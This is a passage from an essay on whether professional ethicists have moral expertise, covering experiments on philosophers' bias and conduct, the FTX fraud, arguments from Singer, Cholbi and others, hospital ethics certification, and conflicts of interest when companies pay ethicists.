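Most of the direct evidence comes from work led by Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path.

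The order in which people read the two cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also seemed to affect which principles philosophers later endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read it second. This looks very like rationalisation, since an irrelevant detail changed their judgements and they then chose a principle to match.

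*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger study of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of each group to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Those participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the others.

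Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as Push, and when Push came first, 45% did. The order effect was about the same size for philosophers as for other graduates, and neither the instruction to reflect nor the enforced wait reduced it. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had settled views about them, were no less affected by order. Professors specialising in ethics were nominally more affected, but that difference could have been chance.

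The same study tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, 800 people will die of a disease unless officials act. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options gave the number who would be saved, and 79% chose it when they gave the number who would die. For other graduates the figures were 43% and 83%. People may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the switch partly rational. But participants who then read a similar case in the opposite wording moved towards an even split, which is hard to explain if the two wordings simply mean different things.

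The 2012 finding about principles did not replicate. This time there was no real difference between the philosophers who read Switch first, 59% of whom endorsed double effect, and those who read it second, 62% of whom did. But only 66 of the philosophers had been in conditions close to the original ones, too few to show that the earlier result was wrong. The philosophers did shift on another principle. Among those who had read a version in which a lever, rather than a push, drops the victim onto the track, 32% later said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Other graduates showed no detectable shift.

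There is strong evidence that philosophers' verdicts are unstable, but mixed evidence that they bend principles to fit those verdicts. Neither finding involves self-interest, because nobody gains from reading Switch first. An adviser may find a client's wishes easier to resist than the order of two questions, because they are a far more obvious influence. But the client company also writes the briefing paper, so it chooses how the options are worded and ordered. These experiments suggest that a doctorate in ethics gives little protection against the effects of those choices.

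### Experiments on ethicists' behaviour

If ethicists used their training mainly to excuse themselves, they might behave worse than other people, or their opinions might fit their conduct suspiciously well. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) asked 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments what they thought was right and what they did in matters such as eating meat, giving to charity, voting and answering students' emails. The researchers checked some of the answers against records.

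| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Said they had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Said they had recently given blood, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Replied to emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |

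The email figures come from a separate test with more than 3,000 messages. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combines these results with others from conferences and libraries. Ethicists were no more likely than other philosophers to pay their conference fees or clear away their cups. Among fairly obscure library books that mostly specialists would borrow, 8.5% of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. Across 17 measures, weighted equally, ethicists broke the norm in question 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

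Ethicists' opinions did not match their conduct unusually well either. The overall correlation between what people approved of and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ethicists condemned meat at three times the rate of their colleagues but ate it about as often as other philosophers, which they would not have done if they had shaped their ethics to suit their habits. On this evidence, ethicists hold stricter opinions than other professors but behave much like them.

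Schwitzgebel and Rust noted that all this work came from a single research group. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner have since repeated the survey with professors at German-speaking universities and got nearly the same result. The exception, as the bioethicist Klugman points out in *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, was that the ethicists were more likely than their colleagues both to think eating meat wrong and to avoid it.

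Klugman thinks neither survey can show whether ethicists are ethical, because the list of behaviours is arbitrary, many answers are self-reported, and comparing ethicists only with other professors could hide an effect of being a professor. He also objects that someone may not have called their mother because she is dead, or may not have given blood because the law forbids it, but the American study excluded such people. His more serious objection is that the surveys took their ethicists from among philosophy professors, while most people who give ethical advice in hospitals have no doctorate in philosophy and work mainly on actual cases.

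The behaviour surveys cover professors' private lives and the experiments use hypothetical cases about boxcars, so neither shows what ethicists do when advising a client. Professors' private conduct may not predict how scrupulously they would advise a drug company or whether they would give in to a flattering executive. The studies do count against the common assumption that a company can trust its ethicist's judgement or character simply because of the training.

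### Why ethicists might behave like everyone else

Rust and Schwitzgebel's *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (2013) offers five explanations for why ethicists behave like their colleagues, without choosing among them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has proposed the bleakest one. He argues that emotion and intuition settle what people approve of and do, and that reasoning works like a lawyer, finding arguments for a position the client has already taken. This fits the similar behaviour, but it fits less well with ethicists' strict views on meat, since reasoning that served their appetites would be unlikely to favour vegetarianism.

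Reflection may change an ethicist's behaviour only on the topics they work on. At philosophy conferences, 3% of people in sessions on environmental ethics left litter behind, against 12% in other sessions. That figure rests on only 67 people, and people who are already tidy may be drawn to the subject.

Most everyday moral reasoning may also be about whether it is acceptable to do less than the best, such as staying on the sofa while a spouse washes the dishes. If careful thought shows that this is allowed about as often as not, ethicists will do fewer things that are actually forbidden without being any kinder on average. Or the field may attract people with weaker moral feelings than most, who have to work out by argument what others sense without effort. Training would then improve them, but only up to the average.

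The explanation most relevant to paid advice is that moral reasoning improves conduct about as much as it corrupts it. The same skills may persuade one person to vote when they would rather stay at home and convince another that stealing a library book is fine. A survey that compares averages would show the same result if reasoning had no effect. The difference matters a great deal to a company, because it hires only a few ethicists, and their conduct may be far from the average.

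### Is rationalisation ever useful?

The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who ran the trolley experiments with Schwitzgebel, has also defended rationalisation. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), he describes someone who acts first, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. He asks why evolution would have produced a mind that does this.

Cushman starts from the fact that instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do and often contain good information. An infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains the act by a belief that heights are dangerous, the explanation is false, because no such belief caused the movement. But the belief itself is true, and the infant can now use it in planning. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

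Several critics replied alongside the article. Ellis and Schwitzgebel objected that Cushman had described an unusual form of rationalisation and overlooked the ordinary kind. Dana, for example, makes up her reasons before she walks away with the money, and she might have handed it back if she hadn't found a passable excuse. Jason D'Cruz made a similar point about a husband who hides his growing debts from his wife and tells himself that the truth would make her unbearably anxious. His rationalisation draws on a wish rather than on an instinct like the infant's, and it leaves him with a false picture of his marriage.

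The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubt that rationalisation is common. In one of Cushman's main examples, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and people then liked the supposed choice better. Dahl and Waltzer point out that ratings rose by only 0.08 on a six-point scale. They also have evidence that people's reasons affect their moral judgements. In their research, 81% of people thought it wrong to push someone to his death to save five others, and nearly half of those explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that the victim had tried to kill the five, only 27% thought it wrong.

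Cushman conceded part of this. He now distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which generally makes a person's reasoning worse, from a self-benefitting kind that draws out information already held in instinct and habit. He accepts that both may use the same mental processes. He also argued that the laboratory effects are small because experimenters get people to make arbitrary choices, from which they can learn nothing.

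Ethicists sometimes look for arguments to support a conclusion that someone already holds, and the value of doing so depends on how that person reached it. Suppose nurses at a trial site feel uneasy about a recruitment practice but can't say why. Helping them find the reason may be the most valuable thing an ethicist does there, because their unease comes from long experience of patients. Doing the same for a sales team would be much less useful if bonuses have shaped the team's habits, because those habits would reflect what earns bonuses.

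### Rationalisation inside companies

Research on corporate fraud mostly concerns self-serving rationalisation. *Business as usual*, a review of scandals at companies such as Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat, tries to explain why many employees who were good parents, gave to charity and were respected in their communities knowingly cooperated in frauds that depended on their help. Part of its explanation is that they had ways of justifying their actions to themselves.

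Criminologists had already listed such justifications. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza described the excuses young offenders gave, which included denying that anyone was hurt, blaming the victim and appealing to a higher loyalty. Office workers might similarly say that the insurers will cover it, that the buyers were professionals who should have checked, or that people's jobs depend on this quarter. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, the psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people disconnect their conscience from what they do.

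According to Rabl and Kühlmann's *Why or why not?* (2009), the management literature assumes that these excuses help to bring corruption about as well as justify it afterwards. Removing excuses that only came afterwards would make wrongdoers feel worse but prevent little. If the assumption is right, however, someone who supplies an excuse beforehand is helping to cause the harm. An in-house ethicist who tells executives that a doubtful plan is defensible may be the reason they go ahead.

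### The case of FTX

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had called himself a utilitarian since his student days. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find ways to do the most good, and he had gone into finance on the theory that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had suggested that career to him and later advised FTX's charitable fund.

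Bankman-Fried also took an unusual view of risk. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin only slightly biased in their favour, because a second million is worth less to them than the first. He argued that this reasoning doesn't apply to someone who means to give the money away, since the second million helps as many strangers as the first. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly.

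Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so the bet always looks worth taking. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly one in 840. Nearly all of the expected value comes from that one outcome, in which the world is 1,024 times as good.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion of it was missing. The money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. At his trial in 2023, his co-founder Gary Wang testified that FTX's software let Alameda, unlike other customers, withdraw money it did not have. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had prepared seven versions of its balance sheet for a lender, and that Bankman-Fried had picked one that hid how much Alameda owed to FTX. Bankman-Fried told the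 jury that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. He appealed, and a federal appeals court in New York heard the case in November 2025.

The best evidence that the philosophy caused the fraud is Ellison's testimony. According to her, Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in utilitarianism, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She said working around him had made her more willing to lie and steal. She also recalled him saying he would flip a coin that would destroy the world on one side and make it more than twice as good on the other. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, which gave her a reason to help the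 prosecution, but Bankman-Fried had said much the same about the coin to Cowen in public.

There are good reasons to doubt that the philosophy alone was enough to cause the fraud. Enron's executives committed a huge fraud without it. Many effective altruists accept the theory and have not stolen anything, and in 2018 a large part of Alameda's staff, including several effective altruists, quit after disputes over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. The theory does not clearly recommend the fraud either. A utilitarian has to count the customers' losses, the likelihood of getting caught and the damage to every cause associated with the culprit, and most utilitarians conclude from such calculations that people should follow ordinary rules of honesty.

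Another reading is that Bankman-Fried used the philosophy to excuse what he wanted to do for other reasons, such as saving his company. He believed in utilitarianism years before the fraud, so the belief can't have been a rationalisation of it, but his application of the belief to customers' deposits could have been. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would ask whether he would have felt entitled to the money without the theory. There is a hint that he would, because at his trial he did not argue that the greater good justified taking the deposits, but said he had believed that Alameda was allowed to borrow them. That excuse needs no moral theory, but a defendant has legal reasons to prefer it, so it is weak evidence of what he told himself in 2022. The false balance sheets are also inconclusive. They suggest that he knew lenders and customers would object, but a sincere utilitarian who thought the objections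 mistaken would have hidden the debt as well.

The remaining possibility is that Bankman-Fried's talk of ethics was for show. A few days after the collapse, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him in messages she later published whether it had been mostly a front, and he agreed that a lot of it had been. He later said he had been referring to things companies do to look good, not to his donations to causes such as pandemic prevention. Neither statement deserves much trust, since he was bitter and ruined when he made the first and trying to repair his reputation when he made the second. Ellison's testimony is also hard to reconcile with this possibility, because someone who only wanted to impress the public would have had little reason to explain to a colleague in private why utilitarianism has no room for a rule against stealing.

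The evidence best fits the view that the philosophy served as an excuse, though it also had some causal effect. Bankman-Fried's motives are hard to establish, and Kaplan, who had watched him testify, concluded that he knew what he was doing was wrong. Ellison's account of herself is clearer. She said that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets, and that she grew comfortable with it over time. In her case, a theory that made honesty negotiable came before the lies and made them easier to tell.

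## Whether there are moral experts and whether ethics can be a profession

The studies of ethicists' conduct don't settle whether ethicists have moral expertise, which means being better than most people at reaching, justifying or explaining moral judgements. People who behave no better than their neighbours may still give better advice, just as a doctor who smokes can diagnose lung disease. If ethicists don't have this expertise, it is hard to say what a company gains by paying them.

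Some leading British philosophers of the twentieth century denied that they had any moral expertise. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, recalls A. J. Ayer's 1949 argument that moral judgements express attitudes and so can't be true or false. Ayer concluded that people were mistaken to look to moral philosophers for guidance. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. He also thought that ethical theory could no more teach people to act rightly than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight could teach them to play golf.

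### Singer's argument

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer attacked this view in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No society has a perfect and undisputed moral code, so anyone who wants to act well must sometimes work out what to do.
2. This requires gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a moral view and correcting for one's own bias, and none of that is easy.
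3. People who understand moral concepts and arguments, and have plenty of time to think, do it better than people who don't.
4. Moral philosophers have this understanding and this time.
5. So moral philosophers should reach well-founded conclusions more often than most people.

Singer needed the claim about imperfect codes to answer Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so being honest doesn't make someone an expert. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. Someone who cares deeply about doing right may still not know whether to tell a rich man that he has overpaid them or give the extra money to famine relief.

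His example of a question that needs hard thinking was whether to eat meat. A person deciding this would want to know how much animals suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and whether the world would have more food without meat. They would also have to allow for their own liking for meat.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that philosophers do all this better. A vet knows more than a philosopher about animal pain, and the trolley experiments suggest that a doctorate in philosophy doesn't remove bias. Training in argument plausibly helps with the remaining tasks, which are selecting the relevant facts and combining them with a moral view.

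Singer's appeal to time has a different fault. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, points out that if two people start from the same moral views and reach the same conclusion, the slower one isn't the greater expert, just as a good chess player sees the move sooner. Time helps people acquire expertise, but having it doesn't make someone an expert, since a company could give any sensible employee a month to think.

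In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) defends Singer by comparing moral philosophers to a person's later self. Someone unsure whether to accept a morally doubtful job will usually gather facts, think of similar cases, look for bias and talk to friends before deciding, because they expect their later self to judge better than their present one. Moral philosophers have done the same for moral questions in general, and they also know the literature and have colleagues who criticise their mistakes. Lohmar argues that if the later self is a better judge, so are moral philosophers.

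Lohmar accepts that philosophers are biased and may even be better than others at finding support for what they already think, but he expects argument with colleagues to make up for this. That is reasonable for published work, but an adviser who works in secret loses much of this protection. Lilly's consultants, for example, gave the company a confidential report on its homeless volunteers, and no colleague could criticise it until the consultants published part of their argument years later.

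### Disagreement, objectivity and common sense

Moral philosophers disagree about abortion, meat and much else after reading the same books. On a yes-or-no question that divides them evenly, half must be wrong, so a client who consults one at random has a 50% chance of getting the wrong answer. This doesn't refute Singer, whose argument requires only that philosophers do better than most people overall. Many questions that trouble a manager, such as whether a consent form misleads people, don't divide philosophers evenly. But opinion shopping is easiest on the hardest questions, where philosophers are divided, because a company can find a qualified ethicist who agrees with it without anyone lying or reasoning badly.

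A sceptic might instead say, with Ayer, that there are no moral truths for anyone to be expert in. Singer replied in 1972 that few philosophers still believed that one person's moral views are as good as another's. He has since replied, more convincingly, that philosophers can show people that their beliefs conflict. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they don't condemn those who fail to save a distant child's life for a similar sum. Someone who sees the conflict has to give up one of these beliefs or find a difference between the cases, whether or not moral judgements can be true. Teachers of ethics also grade essays by the quality of the argument, not by whether they agree with the conclusion.

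David Archard, a philosopher who later chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain, thought neither of these objections succeeds, and in 2011 he offered one he considered stronger. Modern moral philosophers test their theories against common-sense morality, the basic rules about harm, honesty and promises that ordinary people already know and live by. They reject a theory if it implies that torturing a child for fun is fine. The final authority is therefore something everybody has, and philosophers can't claim privileged access to it. Archard also thought philosophers shouldn't want people to defer to them, because in a democracy people should make up their own minds.

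Singer's pond case is a partial answer, since common sense can hardly be the final authority where it contradicts itself. Archard allowed that philosophers may be the only people who can develop a full set of moral judgements from the common starting points. Yet the pond case shows only that we must change at least one of our judgements. Philosophers have no agreed method for deciding whether to give more to distant children or to worry less about the one in the pond.

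### The credentials problem

Suppose that some people are moral experts. In 2007 the American philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that the people who need them have no way of finding them, which he called the credentials problem:

1. People seek moral advice on a hard question because they can't reliably answer it themselves.
2. To know whether an adviser is an expert, they would have to know whether the adviser answers such questions correctly.
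3. Anyone who can tell whether the answers are correct doesn't need the adviser.
4. So those who need a moral expert can't tell who is one.

Moral advice has no test comparable to those for medicine and engineering. Patients can't judge a diagnosis, but they can see whether they recover, and anyone can see whether an engineer's bridge stands. If Lilly had followed every suggestion its consultants made, no later event would have proved that recruiting homeless people was permissible.

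The second premise is a little too strong. People who can't solve a problem can often recognise a good solution, as when they hear the answer to a riddle. Lohmar's job-seeker can later see that their first reaction overlooked something important, and a client may see the same after talking to an ethicist. People can also discount an adviser who contradicts himself or won't explain his reasons. These checks rule out bad advisers, but they don't help much in choosing between two fluent, well-read advisers who disagree.

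A company choosing an ethicist therefore has to go by what it can judge, such as academic rank, famous books, a pleasant manner and whether the advice sounds sensible. The last is dangerous because advice sounds most sensible to people who already agree with it. Managers could interview five candidates in good faith, choose the one whose judgement seems soundest, and end up with the one who shares their opinions.

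Outsiders are in a worse position than the company to judge its choice of adviser. They are no better at identifying moral experts, and they usually don't know whom the company turned down or what advice it received. They see only a name and a university, which show that the adviser is respected, but a company that wanted an excuse would also choose somebody respected.

Moral experts are usually defined as people who reliably give correct moral advice and can justify it. Cholbi added that somebody could do this while being indifferent to whether anyone, including themselves, acts on the advice, and he thought the definition was too weak for that reason. Such an expert is plausible, given how little ethics professors' strict views on meat seem to affect what they eat. Their advice might be just as good, but an adviser who doesn't care has less reason to repeat it when the client is annoyed.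 Cholbi argued that requiring experts to be moved by their own advice doesn't help the client, since it still gives non-experts no usable test for who is an expert.

### Narrower kinds of expertise

Mintz-Woo tries to defend a role for philosophers without assuming that they know what is right, using the distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. Strong Moral Experts know the correct moral position and can reliably work out what it implies when combined with the facts. Weak Moral Experts know several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what each implies. Mintz-Woo claims only that philosophers are well placed to be Weak Moral Experts.

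Someone of this kind advising Ford in 1973 could have told its managers that, if they accepted the memo's other figures, whether a consequentialist would support the fuel-leak rule depended on the dollar value they put on a life, and that a contractualist would compare one burned passenger's complaint with that of a buyer who had to pay another $11. The managers would still have had to decide what to believe, but they would have known what their choice committed them to.

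This makes the credentials problem easier. Ethicists who reject a theory can still agree on what it implies, so an adviser's standing among other philosophers is some evidence of skill at working out implications. But the client can choose which implications to hear about. A company could ask for an honest account of the one theory that favours its plan and publish it, and every step of the reasoning would be valid.

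*Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* objects that the modest position is unstable, because people who understand moral problems better must, other things being equal, also judge them better. That seems right, though other things aren't equal if a philosopher applies a bad theory with unusual consistency. Cholbi (2018), by contrast, argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that an expert is someone whose word others should trust, so a moral expert has to know which theory is correct or best and use it in giving advice. By that standard, Mintz-Woo's advisers are useful but aren't experts.

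Hospital ethicists face this dispute in practice when they have to choose between laying out the options and recommending one. Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, argue that ethicists' training should prepare them to recommend.

The political theorist Keith Dowding argued in 2023 that ethics bodies don't owe their authority to moral expertise. People accept an engineer's statement because the engineer knows more, and they can later check it against events. Dowding calls this content authority. A research ethics committee has governance authority: it can stop a trial because somebody gave it the job of deciding. Its members need to know the rules and the medical facts, but they have no special access to what is right. Commercial compliance advisers, he observes, prove their worth by winning a legal case or calming a public row. Clients can easily check these results, but the results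 have little to do with moral truth.

If Dowding is right, a company's ethics board has only the authority the company gives it, even if a distinguished philosopher chairs it. One example in the literature of people seeking moral advice is a couple who wonder whether the richer set of parents should pay more towards their wedding. Dowding thinks such people have usually half decided and want someone to confirm their decision.

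### What a profession would add

Most patients can't judge a surgeon's skill, so they rely on others who have already judged it. A profession typically controls who may enter, publishes a code of conduct, recognises duties to the public as well as to the client, and can punish or expel members. If ethics had these features, companies and the public could rely on them instead of their own judgement. The comparison below covers the United States.

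| | Entry | Code | Duty beyond the client | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | State licence | Yes | Must report certain infectious diseases | A state board can withdraw the licence |
| Lawyer | Admission to the bar | Yes, and courts enforce it | Must not mislead a court or help a client commit a crime | A court can disbar |
| Auditor | State licence as an accountant | Yes, including rules on independence | Investors rely on the audit of a listed company | Regulators can bar an auditor from the work |
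| Ethicist | Open to anyone | Only in some fields, such as hospital ethics | Depends on the adviser's conscience and contract | Nobody can stop an ethicist from practising |

Auditors are the closest comparison to ethicists, because companies pay auditors for opinions that outsiders depend on. They measure accounts against published standards, so a second auditor can check the first. Ethicists have no agreed standard of that kind for judging, for example, whether Lilly was right to recruit homeless men. A code can't supply one, though it can forbid ethicists to hide conflicts of interest.

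A profession also gives its members some protection. A lawyer who refuses to help with a fraud can tell the client that helping would end her career. In 1998 a task force of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) drafted a code for hospital ethicists that covered advice against the institution's interests. *In Defense of Bioethics* (2009) notes that the task force told ethicists to accept the risk or withdraw from the case rather than shade an opinion to protect themselves. This treated them as individuals answering to their own consciences, without the support of colleagues or rules.

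### Certifying hospital ethicists

Hospital ethics is the best test of whether ethics can become a profession, because people there have tried hardest to make it one. Ethics consultants in American hospitals help patients, families and staff with decisions such as whether to withdraw life support. Yarmolinsky's *Ethics for Ethicists?* (2016) describes how the field's position changed. The 1998 report of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities opposed making consultation a profession, largely because consultants came from so many disciplines. The second edition, in 2011, supported professional standards, and the society has since issued a code. A draft summarised in *Health Care Ethics USA* required consultants to be competent, act with integrity and manage conflicts of interest.

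In 2018 a commission that the society supports began certifying consultants. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of experience, and must pass a standard examination. Those who pass may call themselves Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023) reported that 779 people had qualified by June 2023, out of more than 27,000 consultants in the country. Fox, in *One Letter Apart*, counted 1,010 in the public directory in August 2026, still under 4% of the 27,000.

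The rewards of certification are modest. In a survey of 134 certified consultants in late 2022, about half said their employer had paid some or all of the fees, and 10% had received a raise or a promotion. Some hospitals now list the certificate as preferred in job advertisements. Klugman predicted the difficulty in *Certifying Clinical Ethics* when the scheme began, because certification matters only if employers require it, and hospitals can bill for a doctor's work but not for an ethicist's. He also feared that a single standard would shut out people with unusual backgrounds, and that there may be no single right way to run a consultation.

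A private training company now offers the title Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant, or HCEC-C. According to Fox, who holds the older HEC-C certificate and runs an ethics consulting firm, the newer one requires no initial hours of practice, and the only assessments she could identify were open-book course exams. An outside accreditor has approved the HEC-C, but she found no independent body that had accredited the HCEC-C. No licensing board controls who may use either set of initials. Candidates seem to know the difference, since the newer scheme's opt-in directory listed one person, but a patient reading a consultant's profile probably wouldn't.

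Scofield (2008), in *What Is Medical Ethics Consultation?*, argued that hospital ethicists pass for professionals without having the attributes of a profession. Scofield, a clinical ethicist with a law degree, complained that the work had no clear limits, code, accredited training or licence, so nobody could ensure that consultants were competent. *In Defense of Bioethics* replied that licences don't make a profession. It argued that medicine was a profession even in places that didn't license doctors, while barbers and electricians need licences but don't regulate themselves for the public good. It added that nobody can be a charlatan in a field that has no standards yet, so it would be a sign of progress if someone could fairly be called one.

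That reply is right about licences, but it amounts to accepting that in 2008 there was no standard a consultant could fail, which is what matters to a hospital or patient. Some of the gaps listed in *What is Medical Ethics Consultation?* have since closed, because there is now a code and a serious examination. But both are voluntary, and a consultant who fails the examination or loses the certificate can keep working wherever a hospital allows it.

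The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt thought that no examination could help. In *An Introduction* (2011), he mocked the society's claim to speak for the field, given that only 60 of its roughly 1,600 members had commented on the new standards. His main objection was that there is no single secular morality to be competent in. People disagree about abortion, euthanasia and taxation from incompatible starting points, and philosophers have failed to prove any of these correct. He argued that the morality hospital ethicists know is the one established in law and public policy. In his view, they work much like lawyers without having passed the bar, advising on who may decide for an unconscious patient, or on what to leave out of a patient's notes in case someone sues.

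He concluded that an ethicist who stays within the law may be a well-paid partisan for the client, just as a lawyer may. He wrote that doctors and lawyers can practise on their own, whereas ethicists have no professional integrity apart from the institutions that buy their services. BMJ Blogs' *Healthcare Ethics Consultants' Place in the World of Health Care 'Professionals'* (2016) is more sympathetic to ethicists but supports part of this, observing that each institution defines the consultant's role by its own needs.

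Engelhardt describes much of ethicists' daily work accurately, but his comparison with lawyers fails at the point his argument most depends on. Everyone knows that a lawyer argues for one side, and in court there is an opponent and a judge. When a company quotes its ethicist, it offers the public a judgement that has value only because people don't take it for advocacy. Engelhardt's account would also leave ethicists with nothing to say about a harmful product that is legal, where a company's lawyers can help it least.

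### How advising changes a philosopher's aims

Even a certified expert might think differently once someone is going to act on the advice. Dan Brock, later one of the most respected figures in bioethics, found this as a staff philosopher on a presidential commission on medical ethics that worked from 1978 to 1983. He described the case in "Truth or Consequences" (1987), and Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023) retell it in *Truth and consequences*.

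The commissioners were preparing a report on withdrawing life support. Many believed that killing is far worse than letting someone die, and that switching off a machine only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that doctors may sometimes withdraw treatment but thought this reasoning unsound. If he had convinced the commissioners that the distinction doesn't matter, they might have continued to believe that killing is wrong, concluded that withdrawing treatment was wrong too, and written a policy that harmed patients. The staff learned to let some bad arguments pass, avoid views that would damage their credibility, and present proposals in ways that suited the people with power.

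Brock concluded that scholars should follow an argument wherever it leads, but that people who make policy must care first about its effects. He thought philosophers who advise on policy are right to put effects first, but that this means being "fast and loose with the truth" and treating colleagues as people to manipulate. So he advised philosophers to do policy work only for short periods and to keep their main post in a university.

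Frances Kamm, another philosopher, disagreed about the duty itself. She thought a philosopher on a commission is there mainly to educate its members, and should point out the errors in their reasoning even if a worse policy follows. Mitchell and colleagues look for a position between the two. They argue that Brock's dilemma arises in rare moments of high pressure and shouldn't define the whole job. If a commission rewards manipulation, they think its philosopher should criticise that fault from within. They describe the applied philosopher as both an insider and an outsider, who takes the aims of doctors or officials seriously without being bound by them. They also deny that considering consequences betrays the truth, because the likely effects of giving advice can be part of what makes it good or bad.

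Their reply is persuasive for public commissions, whose members are at least supposed to want a good policy and whose reports anyone can criticise. A company is a harder case because its ethicist may have signed a confidentiality agreement, may have no standing to criticise how the company makes decisions, and has to count the client's profits among the consequences. Brock kept quiet about a bad argument to protect patients. An ethicist who does the same to stay on good terms with a sales director can give the same justification, that it keeps enough influence to do good later.

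Leaving a bad reason uncorrected can do harm even when the motive is good. Commissioners who keep a bad reason for a sound policy may apply it to the next case, where it leads them to the wrong decision, and the philosopher who knew better may have left the commission by then.

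## Ethicists paid by the companies they judge

The commission that employed Brock had nothing to gain from one answer over another. A company that asks an ethicist whether it may sell a product usually gains from a yes, and it pays the ethicist. This creates a conflict of interest, meaning that the ethicist's own gain could bias a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. Elliott (2001), in *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, gives the example of a police officer who takes money to overlook a speeding driver and has still taken a bribe even if he then writes the ticket.

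### How money affects advice

A company could bribe an ethicist to give the answer it wants. Drug companies keep their research plans confidential, so outsiders might never learn of the deal. Rasmussen still thinks bribery is unlikely, because an ethicist's approval has some value to a drug company but probably too little to justify risking a scandal, and because regulators check drugs before the public can use them. Her second reason is weaker outside medicine, because no regulator checks most software before people use it.

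Unconscious bias is probably far more common than deliberate bias. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that a more typical doctor with a conflict of interest knows that treatment B pays more than treatment A, sincerely puts patients first, isn't sure which treatment is better, and concludes that it could well be B. They say that people who worry about conflicts of interest instead picture a doctor who knows A is better for the patient but prescribes B because it pays more.

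Bias of this kind depends on uncertainty, and ethicists mostly get the uncertain questions. Their mistakes are also corrected less often than those of other advisers. Cain notes in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron still recommended its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in fees since 1986, and many banks were seeking such business while they advised investors. The bankruptcy proved the analysts wrong, but if an ethicist hoping for another contract approves a doubtful product, no comparable event may ever show that the approval was a mistake.

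A company can also pay for the advice it wants without changing the adviser's opinion. Rasmussen calls this "cherry picking". A company that wants to do research on embryos, for example, reads what bioethicists have published and hires one who has already defended such research. She gives the opinion she would have given unpaid, and she may never learn why the company chose her. An investigation of her honesty would find nothing wrong, but the public would hear an opinion the company had selected.

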